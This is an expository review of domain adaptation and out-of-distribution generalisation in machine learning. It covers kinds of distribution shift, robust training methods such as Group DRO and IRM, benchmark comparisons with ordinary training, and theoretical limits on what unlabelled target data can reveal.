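# Domain adaptation and out-of-distribution generalisation: what unlabelled and few labelled target examples add

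## Source, target and what may be known about the target

Domain adaptation and out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation are areas of machine learning that deal with models trained on labelled data from one setting, the source, and used to make predictions in another, the target, where the data differ. In domain adaptation, the people who build the model also have some data from the target, which may be unlabelled inputs or a few labelled examples. In OOD generalisation, they have no target data.

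Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and tested it on X-rays from there and two other sources. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without; guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.802 on new X-rays from Mount Sinai, 0.717 on those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 0.756 on those from an Indiana hospital network. The drop in Indiana could have been chance, since only 39 of the 3,807 images from there showed pneumonia. Ordinary overfitting does not explain the gap between sites, because none of the test images were used in training.

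The hospitals differed in several ways. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. The label also varied in meaning, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist had raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites.

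### Domains, error and ordinary training

A domain is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as an X-ray, and y is its label, such as "pneumonia". Pₛ(x, y) denotes the source and Pₜ(x, y) the target. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) uses this definition and requires both domains to share an input space and a set of labels. When the input space or label set may also differ, the problem is usually called transfer learning.

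Some theoretical work, including *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy* (2014), instead defines a domain as a distribution over inputs plus a labelling function, which gives each input exactly one correct label. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) calls that an oversimplification, since real labels contain noise and depend on factors missing from the input. For example, a doctor diagnoses pneumonia from the patient's history and symptoms as well as the X-ray, so two patients with nearly identical X-rays can have different diagnoses.

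A model h maps each input to a predicted label, and a loss function ℓ puts a cost on each mistake. The target error is the expected loss on the target:

eₜ(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Pₜ.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, eₜ(h) is the share of target examples that the model gets wrong. The source error eₛ(h) is defined the same way, with Pₛ in place of Pₜ.

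Nobody can compute either quantity exactly, because only samples are available. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), therefore picks the model with the lowest average loss on the n labelled source examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that when training and test data share a distribution, the average error over n source examples approaches the true error as n grows. Under a shift, the average still converges, but to the source error. More source data then makes the estimate of source error more precise without closing the gap between source and target error.

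### How much the learner knows about the target

The settings below run from no knowledge of the target to a great deal.

| Setting | What the learner holds | What it has to do well on |
|---|---|---|
| OOD generalisation | Labelled source data, often from several domains | Domains not yet seen |
| Test-time adaptation | A source-trained model, and target inputs as they arrive | Those inputs, during use |
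| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled source data, and target inputs collected in advance | The known target |
| Few-shot adaptation | Labelled source data, a few labelled target examples, often unlabelled ones too | The known target |
| Supervised adaptation | Labelled source data and many labelled target examples | The known target |

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates OOD generalisation with a model that learns from sketches, cartoons and paintings and then has to classify photographs. When there are several source domains, as here, the setting is also called domain generalisation. Because the model has no photographs to learn from, it has to rely on the assumption that something about the task stays the same across all four styles. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) observes that domain generalisation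 methods differ mainly in which invariance they assume and how they estimate it from the training domains.

Test-time adaptation uses target inputs only at inference, when the model is adapted on test samples without class labels (*DOME*, 2026). One of the earliest methods, described in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), modifies batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals by their typical mean and spread. The method recomputes these statistics from the test inputs, so that a scanner that produces darker images, for example, no longer distorts the rescaling. There are no labels to show when to stop updating the model, and *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025), a work on medical image segmentation, describes finding a generic stopping rule as an open problem, even for images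 from a single target domain.

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner has a collection of unlabelled target inputs to study before deployment. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, built a realistic version of this setting for detecting tumours in tissue slides. Three hospitals supply labelled training images, a fourth supplies labelled images for tuning, and a fifth is the target. The learner may use 600,030 unlabelled images from the fifth hospital, but it is scored on a separate, labelled set from there, so it has to do well on new images from that hospital. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* also allows a goal that sounds easier, which is to label the same target samples the learner already has.

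A few labelled target examples help more than their number suggests, because the learner can check its predictions against them. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, point out that methods without target labels can fail with no straightforward way to detect the failure. They also describe a trade-off in few-shot adaptation, where relying on the plentiful source data introduces its bias, while relying on a small target sample means fitting its chance variation.

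Source data become less necessary as the number of target labels grows. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, transferred models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a large US intensive-care database to a Swiss one. A convolutional network trained on the US records and used unchanged reached an AUC of 0.689 on Swiss patients. The same kind of network trained from scratch reached only 0.567 with 5% of the Swiss training records (about 1,200 stays), but 0.748 with all 24,055 stays.

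### A known target or any target

Adaptation aims for low error on one given target. If engineers adapt a pneumonia model to the NIH hospital and it then does badly in Indiana, the adaptation has not failed, because Indiana was not the target.

The aim of OOD generalisation is harder to define, because "a domain not yet seen" could be almost anything. One way to define it, which Wang and colleagues review, is to assume that domains themselves come from a distribution, like hospitals drawn at random from all hospitals, and to minimise the expected error on a new draw. Another is to minimise the error on the worst target in a specified set. Experiments use a cruder substitute. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hide one domain, train on the others, test on the hidden one, and repeat with each domain hidden in turn. This test is fair only if nobody used the hidden domain to tune the model, and they complain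 that many published comparisons do not make clear how the tuning was done.

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* treats domain adaptation as a special case of OOD generalisation in which something is already known about the target, whereas Wang and colleagues reserve the term "OOD generalisation" for the case with no target data. The narrower usage is more helpful when the question is what target data adds.

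### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

Here P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y|x) is the probability of a label given an input, P(y) is how common each class is, and P(x|y) is what inputs look like within a class. The main kinds of shift are named according to which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of dogs sitting on grass and then given an unusual picture, of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, which should still be labelled "dog".

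Under label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. For example, influenza is common in January and rare in July, but people who catch it have much the same cough and fever in both months.

Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes. For example, the search query "football" usually means soccer in London and American football in Dallas.

Label shift and concept shift overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x), so a change in class frequencies generally also changes the probability of a label given an input. For example, a fever in July is weaker evidence of influenza than a fever in January. Label shift has its own name because the change follows entirely from the class frequencies, which makes it far easier to correct than an arbitrary change in how labels depend on inputs. Tamang and colleagues instead use "concept shift" to mean that new classes appear after training, such as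 a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. In the settings described here, both domains have the same classes.

Label shift explains part of the pneumonia study's results. Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold separately at each site so that the Mount Sinai model caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. Of the X-rays it flagged, 48% showed pneumonia at Mount Sinai, but only 1.4% did at NIH. Lower prevalence accounts for most of that drop. If the model had kept its Mount Sinai rates of hits and false alarms and only the prevalence had fallen to 1.2%, about 2% of the flagged X-rays would have shown pneumonia. Label shift alone would have left the AUC at 0.802, because AUC compares sick patients with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each. The AUC fell, so the images within each class, or the standard for labelling them, must have changed as well. *External validation of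 predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, a study of children with suspected appendicitis, found a similar mixture of causes. Its models did worse at a second hospital, partly because appendicitis was not equally common there and possibly also because referral and documentation practices differed.

Real shifts are therefore seldom pure, but some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. In their lecture notes *Domain Adaptation*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2023) call the problem impossible when the source and target distributions are unrelated, because the source labels then carry no information about the target labels.

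### Two rules that fit the source equally well

A toy example makes it possible to see exactly what each kind of target data contributes. Every input is a coloured shape, either a circle or a square, and either red or blue. The label is 1 or 0. In the source, half the examples are red circles with label 1 and half are blue squares with label 0. Two rules predict the label perfectly:

- the shape rule predicts 1 for circles and 0 for squares;
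- the colour rule predicts 1 for red and 0 for blue.

In the target, all four combinations are equally common, and the label depends only on shape. The shape rule has a target error of 0. The colour rule is wrong on every red square and every blue circle, so its error is one half.

With no target data, a learner cannot tell the two rules apart. Both have zero source error however many source examples it has, so ERM may return either, depending on the biases of the training method. Labelling by shape is correct in both domains and only the mix of inputs changes, so the shift seems mild. The stable labelling rule still does not help the learner with red squares, because the source contains none.

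Zech and colleagues created a similar problem with real X-rays. They found that a network could identify whether an image came from NIH or Mount Sinai more than 99.9% of the time, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The hospital therefore corresponds to colour, and signs of disease to shape. In one training set of 20,000 patients, half from each site, they set the pneumonia rate at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for NIH, which made the hospital a strong clue to the diagnosis. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.899 on new data from the same mixture and 0.641 on data from Indiana. When both sites had a rate of 5%, the model learned less about hospitals, and the figures were 0.739 and 0.732. The Indiana scores are imprecise because there were so few cases, but the gap under unequal rates is much too large to be due to chance.

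In the toy example, the learner can see from the unlabelled target inputs that half of them are red squares or blue circles, on which the two rules disagree. Since there are only two labels, exactly one rule is right on each of those inputs, so the two rules' target errors must add up to at least one half. The learner now knows that choosing the wrong rule could cause many errors, and on which inputs they would occur. It does not know which rule is wrong, because the inputs would look the same if colour decided the label. A model that adapts at test time faces an even harder problem, because it must label the first red square as soon as it appears.

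One label can be enough to decide between the two rules. If a red square has label 0, the colour rule is wrong. This assumes that the label is free of noise and that one of the two rules is correct. The rules must also disagree on the labelled example. A labelled red circle would not help, because both rules give it the same label. The number of randomly chosen labels a learner needs therefore depends on how often the rules disagree.

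## Generalising with no target data

A learner without target data can aim for low error on average over possible domains, or on the worst of them.

### Average and worst-case aims

If Q is the distribution from which the sources and the target come, the average-case aim is to

minimise E[e_D(h)], with D drawn from Q.

Researchers first posed domain generalisation this way, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). If U is the set of domains that the target might be, the worst-case aim is to

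minimise max e_D(h), over all D in U.

Minimising average error and minimising worst-case error can favour different models. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, compare a model that errs on 30% of examples in every domain with one that makes no errors in half the domains and errs on 50% of examples in the other half. ERM on the pooled data selects the second model because its average error is lower, at 25%, although the first has the lower worst-case error. Quantile risk minimisation is a compromise that requires low error on most domains, say 90%, and sets no requirement for the rest.

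The worst-case aim requires no probabilities over domains, but someone has to choose U, and a careless choice can make the aim useless. Suppose U contains a domain and a copy of it with every yes-or-no label reversed. Any model's error rates on the two add up to 1, so its worst error rate is at least one half, which random guessing already achieves.

### What robustness costs

Suppose that in every hospital, a medical test is positive for 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. Hospitals differ only in prevalence, the share of people who are ill, so this is label shift. A rule that predicts illness whenever the test is positive misses 20% of the ill and raises a false alarm for 20% of the healthy, so its error rate is 20% at every prevalence.

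If the prevalence could be anything, no rule has a lower worst-case error than following the signal. At a hospital where half the patients are ill, suppose that out of 100 patients, 40 ill and 10 healthy ones have a positive signal, and 10 ill and 40 healthy ones have a negative signal. Following the signal produces 20 mistakes, and any other rule produces more. Every rule's worst-case error is therefore at least 20%.

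At 5% prevalence, though, the best rule is to always answer "healthy". Out of 1,000 people, 50 are ill, and 40 of those have a positive signal, but so do 190 of the 950 healthy people. Even someone with a positive signal therefore has only a 17% chance of being ill. The rule is wrong for 5% of people at this prevalence, but would be wrong for 95% if prevalence were 95%.

| Prevalence | Follow the signal | Always "healthy" | Always "ill" |
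|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% wrong | 5% wrong | 95% wrong |
| 50% | 20% wrong | 50% wrong | 50% wrong |
| 95% | 20% wrong | 95% wrong | 5% wrong |

A hospital that knows its prevalence is 5% can cut its error from 20% to 5%. The robust rule gives up that gain to guard against high error at hospitals with quite different patients. Knowing about the target helps here even though the signal works equally well everywhere, and under label shift a hospital can estimate its prevalence from unlabelled inputs alone.

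Minimising average error can favour the risky rule of always answering "healthy". That rule's error equals the prevalence, so if prevalence averages 10% across hospitals, its expected error is 10%, compared with 20% for following the signal. All these figures count a missed illness and a false alarm equally. If a miss is worse, following the signal becomes the better choice at lower prevalences too, but the best rule still depends on the prevalence.

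### Distributionally robust training

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the highest error on any source domain instead of the average error across them. During training, it gives each source a weight, raises the weights of the sources with the largest losses, and updates the model on the weighted total of the losses.

Minimising the highest error across the source domains also protects against some domains outside the training data. The error on a mixture of sources is a weighted average of the errors on each source, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Apart from sampling error, that highest error is therefore an upper bound for any target that is a mixture of the sources, but it may not be for other targets.

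If the source hospitals in the medical example have prevalences of 10% and 90%, their mixtures cover every prevalence in between, and the best worst-case rule is to follow the signal. If the prevalences are 2% and 10%, that rule is always to answer "healthy", which fails badly at a hospital with a prevalence of 95%. Group DRO doesn't help with the coloured shapes either, because reweighting the source data cannot produce a red square.

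### Invariant prediction

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is an attempt to reach targets that are not mixtures of the sources. It splits the model into a featuriser φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It then looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every source domain:

minimise Σ eᵢ(w∘φ) over the sources i, where w must also minimise eᵢ(w∘φ) on each source taken alone.

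That is hard to solve exactly because each constraint is itself an optimisation problem. In practice, training adds a penalty on the slope of each source's loss with respect to w, since the slope is zero when w is optimal for that source.

A noisier version of the coloured shapes has two source domains, with both labels equally common in each. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both, while colour matches it 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. ERM selects colour because it is the better predictor in both sources. IRM rejects colour because "red" means a 90% chance of label 1 in one source and an 80% chance in the other, so no single colour-based classifier gives the right probability in both. It accepts shape, which matches the label equally often in both. If colour matches the label only 10% of the time in the target, the colour rule is wrong on 90% of examples and the shape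 rule on 25%. IRM has to compare probabilities because predicting label 1 for red is the best colour rule in both sources, so colour would pass a test that compared only predicted labels.

IRM relies on the sources differing enough to expose the unstable features. If colour had matched the label 90% of the time in both sources, it would have passed IRM's test. IRM also assumes that whatever was stable across the sources stays stable in the target, and it tests for only one kind of stability. The signal in the medical example fails the test because a positive signal means a 17% chance of illness at 5% prevalence and an 80% chance at 50% prevalence. The chance of a positive signal given illness stays the same across hospitals, but IRM does not test for that.

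### Models that survive every source

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, ask what a learner can achieve without assuming any relation between sources and target. Their motivating case is a diagnostic tool that data-rich research hospitals develop and rural clinics use. An absolute guarantee, such as "at most 10% error at any clinic", is impossible. If the research hospitals all serve identical populations and the rural population is markedly different, even plentiful hospital data may have no bearing on rural patients.

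Dwork and her co-authors therefore compare the learner with the models that the source data cannot rule out. They begin with a class of candidate models, or hypotheses, and assume that at least one has an error of at most α on every source. Each source then eliminates the hypotheses whose error on it exceeds a threshold β, which is at least α. The survivors form the benchmark:

F(β) = {h : eᵢ(h) ≤ β on every source i}.

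The learner must, with high probability, return a model ĥ whose error on any target is at most slightly above that of the worst survivor there:

eₜ(ĥ) ≤ max eₜ(h) + ε, with the maximum over h in F(β).

The learner is compared with the worst survivor because the source data give no reason to prefer one survivor to another. In the original coloured-shapes example, both rules fit the source perfectly, so both survive. The colour rule has a target error of one half, so the guarantee is no better than chance. If a second source contains enough red squares to push the colour rule's error above β, only the shape rule survives, and the guarantee becomes useful. Its strength thus depends on how informative the sources are, and the learner cannot tell from source data alone how strong it is on a particular target.

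The number of labelled source examples this takes depends on the number of sources, k, and on the VC dimension of the class, d. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is: it is the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Up to logarithmic factors, and for a fixed chance of failure, the requirement is of the order

β/(β − α)² × k × d.

The factor k arises because a bad hypothesis may fail on just one source. Dwork and colleagues construct hard cases in which one hypothesis does well on every source and each of the others exceeds the threshold on exactly one. The learner has to examine every source closely to find the good hypothesis.

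The requirement drops if the benchmark also includes hypotheses that fail on a small share γ of the sources. It is then of the order

β/(β − α)² × d/γ,

provided γ is at least 1/k. Any hypothesis outside this larger benchmark fails on more than a share γ of the sources, so a source picked at random exposes it with a probability above γ. The learner can test a random selection of sources instead of all of them. With 1,000 hospitals and γ at 1%, the factor multiplying d falls from 1,000 to 100, and with 10,000 hospitals it would still be 100.

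This guarantee is weaker, because the worst member of a larger benchmark may do worse on the target. If a hypothesis fails at 1% of hospitals and those are the ones most like the rural clinic, it still counts as a survivor. Accepting the weaker guarantee also reduces the number of labelled examples needed, but not necessarily the number of hospitals. When domains are drawn at random, the number the learner must see still depends on the domain shattering dimension, a measure of complexity that Dwork, Hu and Shao introduced. A small labelled sample from the target does not lower the source requirement in the worst case either.

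### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed to test whether specialised methods beat ERM under equal conditions. They compared nine algorithms, including ERM, on seven image datasets, and tried each algorithm with 20 random choices of settings for every hidden domain. They repeated the study three times with fresh random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks.

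They also varied how they chose among the settings. One procedure used held-out data from the source domains, and another, included only for comparison, used labelled data from the target. The table gives accuracy for four of the methods. CORAL trains the network so that its features have the same mean and covariance in every source domain. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour is related to the label differently in each domain.

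| Method | Seven datasets, settings chosen on sources | Seven datasets, settings chosen on target | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on sources | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any selection procedure. IRM had a large advantage on Colored MNIST, the dataset closest to the problem it addresses, but only when its settings were chosen using target labels. Held-out source data are a poor guide to how strong IRM's penalty should be, because a model that relies on colour can score well on them. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged about 69% against ERM's 71%, even when target labels were used to choose the settings.

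Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's good results to a larger network, strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning. They do not claim that ERM is unbeatable, and they accept that some rival methods might improve with similar treatment.

In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) strengthened the baseline further while keeping ERM's objective. They trained for longer, retrained on the validation data, averaged the network's weights over the course of training, and started from better pretrained weights. With the same network architecture, average accuracy on five of the DomainBed datasets rose from 64.2% to 68.9%, just above the 68.1% of the best earlier combination of methods. Without retraining on the validation data, it was 67.7%, slightly below that combination. The comparison is also uneven because the better starting weights are not part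 of ERM itself.

Starting weights matter even more with CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions from the web. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024), a CLIP model with no further training scored 71.5% on the five datasets, and ERM training on the source domains lowered that to 65.5%. CLIPood, a method that keeps the model close to its pretrained state, reached 78.1%. ERM is clearly beatable here, although the tuning was not equal because each method used the settings recommended in its own paper. CORAL reached only 65.0%, which suggests that preserving what the model learned in pretraining mattered more than matching features across the sources.

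The same experiments cast doubt on whether such a test is free of target data, since the web images used in pretraining may include pictures much like the target's. Teterwak and colleagues split the test images by how well the pretrained model already matched them with their correct labels. On the poorly matched images, the best combination of methods scored 57.2% and ERM scored 47.0%, while a model trained with target labels reached 75.8%.

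Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, using tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and describe the gains over ERM as marginal, but their results are more favourable than that. On diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, ERM averaged 69.9% and the best method, MOOSA, averaged 78.2%. On recognising actions in unfamiliar kitchens, the best method beat ERM by four to six points, depending on the inputs.

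It is hard to know in advance which method to use. MBCD was the best method on kitchen videos with sound but the worst on motor faults, where it fell below ERM. MOOSA was more dependable. When trained on several source domains, its average accuracy was one to eight points higher than ERM's on every combination of dataset and inputs. Its additional training tasks include predicting one kind of input from another, so its success is not clear evidence for invariance across domains. On motor faults, its accuracy was still far below the 99.9% of a model trained on the target.

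### When information about the domain helps

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, offer one explanation for ERM's good record. On the usual image benchmarks, a single classifier can be right in every domain, because a dog has the same label in a photograph and in a sketch. ERM on pooled data can find that classifier if the model is flexible enough. They use "posterior drift" to mean concept shift in which the best answer for the same input varies substantially between domains. No single classifier is then best in every domain, and the model needs some information about the domain an input comes from.

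In one setting, each domain comes with a description m, such as an annotator's age or the style of an image, which is available in both training and use. An ordinary model predicts from the input x alone, while a domain-informed model predicts from x and m together. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, adding the description never raises the average error. How much it lowers the error depends on how often it changes the best answer and how much more likely the new answer is than the next best.

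Suppose half the searches for "football" come from London, where 90% of people mean soccer, and half from Dallas, where 90% mean American football. A model that doesn't know the city is wrong half the time. Adding the city as a description of the domain cuts the error rate to 10%, a gain of 40 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this gain. If the best answer given the description is always more probable than the next best by at least g, and two independently drawn descriptions for the same input lead to different best answers with probability at least r, the gain is at least g × r/2. In the football example g is 0.8 and r is 0.5, so the bound is 20 points, half the true gain.

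Information that changes the probabilities without changing the best answer does not reduce the error. In the medical example, a hospital that learns its prevalence is 5% rather than 15% should revise every patient's chance of illness, but it should still answer "healthy" every time because that is the best rule at any prevalence below 20%.

Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks. In the first, the model had to predict how a particular person would rate the sentiment of a sentence on a five-point scale. Adding the person's demographic profile raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%, while D3G, another method that uses such descriptions, reached only 54.2%. The 90.5% figure should be treated with caution, because it would mean that demographics account for most of the disagreement between people.

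The second task was to predict star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, for reviewers who were not in the training data. The description was a sample of 20 other reviews by the same reviewer, without their ratings. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, a small gain given the reported uncertainty of 1.1 points in the ordinary model's result.

The third task was to classify images in four styles, and the theory predicts little benefit from adding a description of the style. Adding it raised accuracy from 95.0% to 95.4% with a small CLIP model and made no difference with a large one, which scored 98.6% with or without it. A small model may gain from the description because it is not flexible enough to represent the single classifier that works for every style.

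Strictly speaking, the Amazon experiment uses target data, because the 20 reviews are unlabelled inputs from the target domain. Zhu and colleagues suggest using such inputs whenever no separate description of the domain is available.

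## What unlabelled target inputs can and cannot reveal

Unlabelled target inputs reveal only Pₜ(x), the distribution of inputs in the target domain. Two target domains with the same input distribution but opposite labels produce indistinguishable unlabelled samples, so inferring anything about target labels requires an assumption about how the source and target domains are related.

### Three common assumptions

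Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that researchers often make to justify adaptation:

- **Similar inputs.** Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some set of inputs, A. The divergence between the domains is 2 max |Pₛ(A) − Pₜ(A)|, with the maximum over all such sets, and it has to be small.
- **Small joint error.** Some classifier in the class does well in both domains, so that λ = min [eₛ(h) + eₜ(h)] is small.
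- **Covariate shift.** P(y|x) is the same in both domains.

If the source and target inputs are similar and the joint error is small, a classifier that does well on the source also does well on the target, so ordinary training on the source succeeds without using the target inputs. Assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing, and Ben-David and colleagues proved that it cannot replace either condition.

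To see why covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough, suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 2,000. Each classifier predicts 1 below some cut-off and 0 from the cut-off upwards. The source consists of the odd numbers, all with label 0, and the target consists of the even numbers. Any two of these classifiers disagree on an unbroken run of numbers, in which the counts of odd and even numbers differ by at most one. The source and target probabilities of the run therefore differ by at most 1 in 1,000, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no number occurs in both domains and so none can change its label.

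The learner would see the same data whether the even numbers all have label 0 or all have label 1. If they have label 0, the classifier that always answers 0 is perfect. If they have label 1, that classifier is wrong on the whole target, and no cut-off has a joint error below 1.

The coloured shapes show why covariate shift and a small joint error are not enough either. The source still has red circles with label 1 and blue squares with label 0, but suppose the target now has only red squares and blue circles. Whether shape or colour decides the target labels, the matching rule is perfect in both domains, so the joint error is 0. Covariate shift also holds, because the domains again have no inputs in common. But the two rules agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, so the inputs are very different and the learner cannot tell which rule to keep.

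In both examples, the two possible targets have opposite labels, so any classifier's error rates on them add up to 1 and the learner does no better than guessing on at least one of them. The general theorems show that, for every learner and every sample size, some labelling of the target gives the learner an error of at least one half with probability at least one half. More data of the same kinds do not help, because neither sample contains a labelled target input.

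The domains in these examples have no inputs in common, but Ben-David and colleagues note that the examples don't depend on this. For any given sample size, each missing input could have a source probability so small that the learner would be unlikely to meet such an input. Photographs are similar, since an identical image almost never appears in both samples. The covariate shift assumption connects only the labels of identical inputs, so it places almost no constraint on the labels of new ones. People who find it reassuring are usually assuming something stronger, that similar inputs have similar labels.

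Unlabelled data can test only one of the three assumptions, that the inputs are similar across domains. Testing the other two requires target labels. In the example with odd and even numbers, the domains would score as almost identical on a similarity test, but the target error could still be 100%.

### The same data with opposite results

A learner can also use target inputs to change how it trains. Reweighting gives more weight to source examples from regions where target inputs are common, so that the weighted source resembles the target. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two tasks in which the learner sees the same data, but reweighting helps in one and hurts in the other.

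Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the classifiers again predict 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. Source inputs are spread evenly over the range. Their labels are 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The best cut-off for the source is 0.7, which is wrong only on the top tenth of the range. A cut-off of 1 is wrong on the fifth of the range between 0.7 and 0.9.

All the target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. Ordinary training picks the cut-off at 0.7 and therefore predicts 0 for the whole target. Reweighting concentrates on the source examples above 0.9, which all have label 1, so it moves the cut-off to 1 and predicts 1 for the whole target. With large samples, the target errors are:

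| True target labels | Ordinary training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 100% | 0% |
| All 0 | 0% | 100% |

If the target labels are all 0, they contradict the source labels in the same range, which would violate the covariate shift assumption. The proof avoids this by alternating source and target inputs above 0.9, like odd and even numbers. Even knowing the joint error would not have helped the learner foresee the failure, because the joint error is 20% in the task where reweighting succeeds and only 10% in the task where it fails.

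Most people would bet on label 1 because every nearby source example has it. That is usually sensible, but it assumes that similar inputs have similar labels. The result therefore shows that covariate shift alone cannot justify reweighting, and that ignoring the target inputs is no safer. It does not show that reweighting is generally a bad idea.

### Trading source labels for target inputs

In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved that unlabelled target inputs can reduce the number of labelled source examples a learner needs. They assumed covariate shift and two further conditions that seem to make the task easy, namely that every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target, and that some classifier in a small, known class makes no errors on the target.

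Suppose there are a million possible inputs, half with label 1 and half with label 0, in no particular pattern. The inputs are all equally common in the source. The target contains only one of these halves, and the learner doesn't know which. The learner can choose between two classifiers, "always 1" and "always 0".

One labelled target example would settle the choice, but no number of source examples alone could, because they look the same whichever half is the target. If the learner also has unlabelled target inputs, it can search for an input that occurs in both samples. The source label of that input is the correct label for every target input.

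With n source examples and m target inputs, the expected number of matches is n × m / 1,000,000. A learner with 1,000 of each can expect one match. With 10,000 target inputs, it needs only 100 source examples to expect one match, so unlabelled target data directly replace labelled source data.

The total can still be enormous. Let |X| be the number of possible inputs. Ben-David and Urner proved that no learner can guarantee a target error of at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, on every task that meets the conditions if

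n + m < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × |X|).

With ε and δ both at 10%, a million possible inputs require about 775 examples in total. For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, which have 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, the requirement rises to more than 800 trillion. The classifiers are almost as simple as possible, so the difficulty comes from identifying which part of the source is relevant.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a procedure with an upper bound on the data it needs. The learner discards every source example whose input is missing from the target sample, and then trains normally on the rest. Discarding helps because the classifier that is perfect on the target is also perfect on the examples that remain, even if it is wrong on much of the source. If C is the lowest ratio of an input's source probability to its target probability, and d is the VC dimension of the class,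 the procedure needs, up to logarithmic factors,

- labelled source examples of the order d / (Cε);
- unlabelled target inputs of the order |X| / ε.

The number of labels needed no longer depends on how many inputs are possible. It is 1/C times the number needed to learn in a single domain. Only the unlabelled sample has to grow with the input space, which is worthwhile only if target inputs are easy to collect and the space is not too large.

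Exact matches do not occur with continuous measurements, so the learner divides the space into small boxes and keeps the source examples from boxes that contain a target input. This works if inputs with different labels are always at least a distance γ apart. The number of boxes rises steeply with the number of measurements per input. If each measurement runs from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.1, two measurements need 225 boxes and ten need more than a quadrillion. This assumption about the labels makes adaptation possible in principle, but the guarantee has little practical use when inputs have many measurements.

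Target inputs are sometimes unnecessary. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, points out that under covariate shift with fixed labels, a classifier's target error is at most eₛ(h)/C. If C is one half, a source error of 1% guarantees a target error of at most 2%. A learner whose class contains a perfect classifier for the source can therefore succeed with enough source data alone. In the example with a million inputs, both classifiers are wrong on half the source, so the bound on target error is an uninformative 100%.

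### Whether inputs cause labels

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argue that the value of unlabelled inputs depends on whether the inputs cause the label (causal prediction) or the label causes the inputs (anticausal prediction). Their argument assumes that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how common each cause is, so knowing one gives no information about the other.

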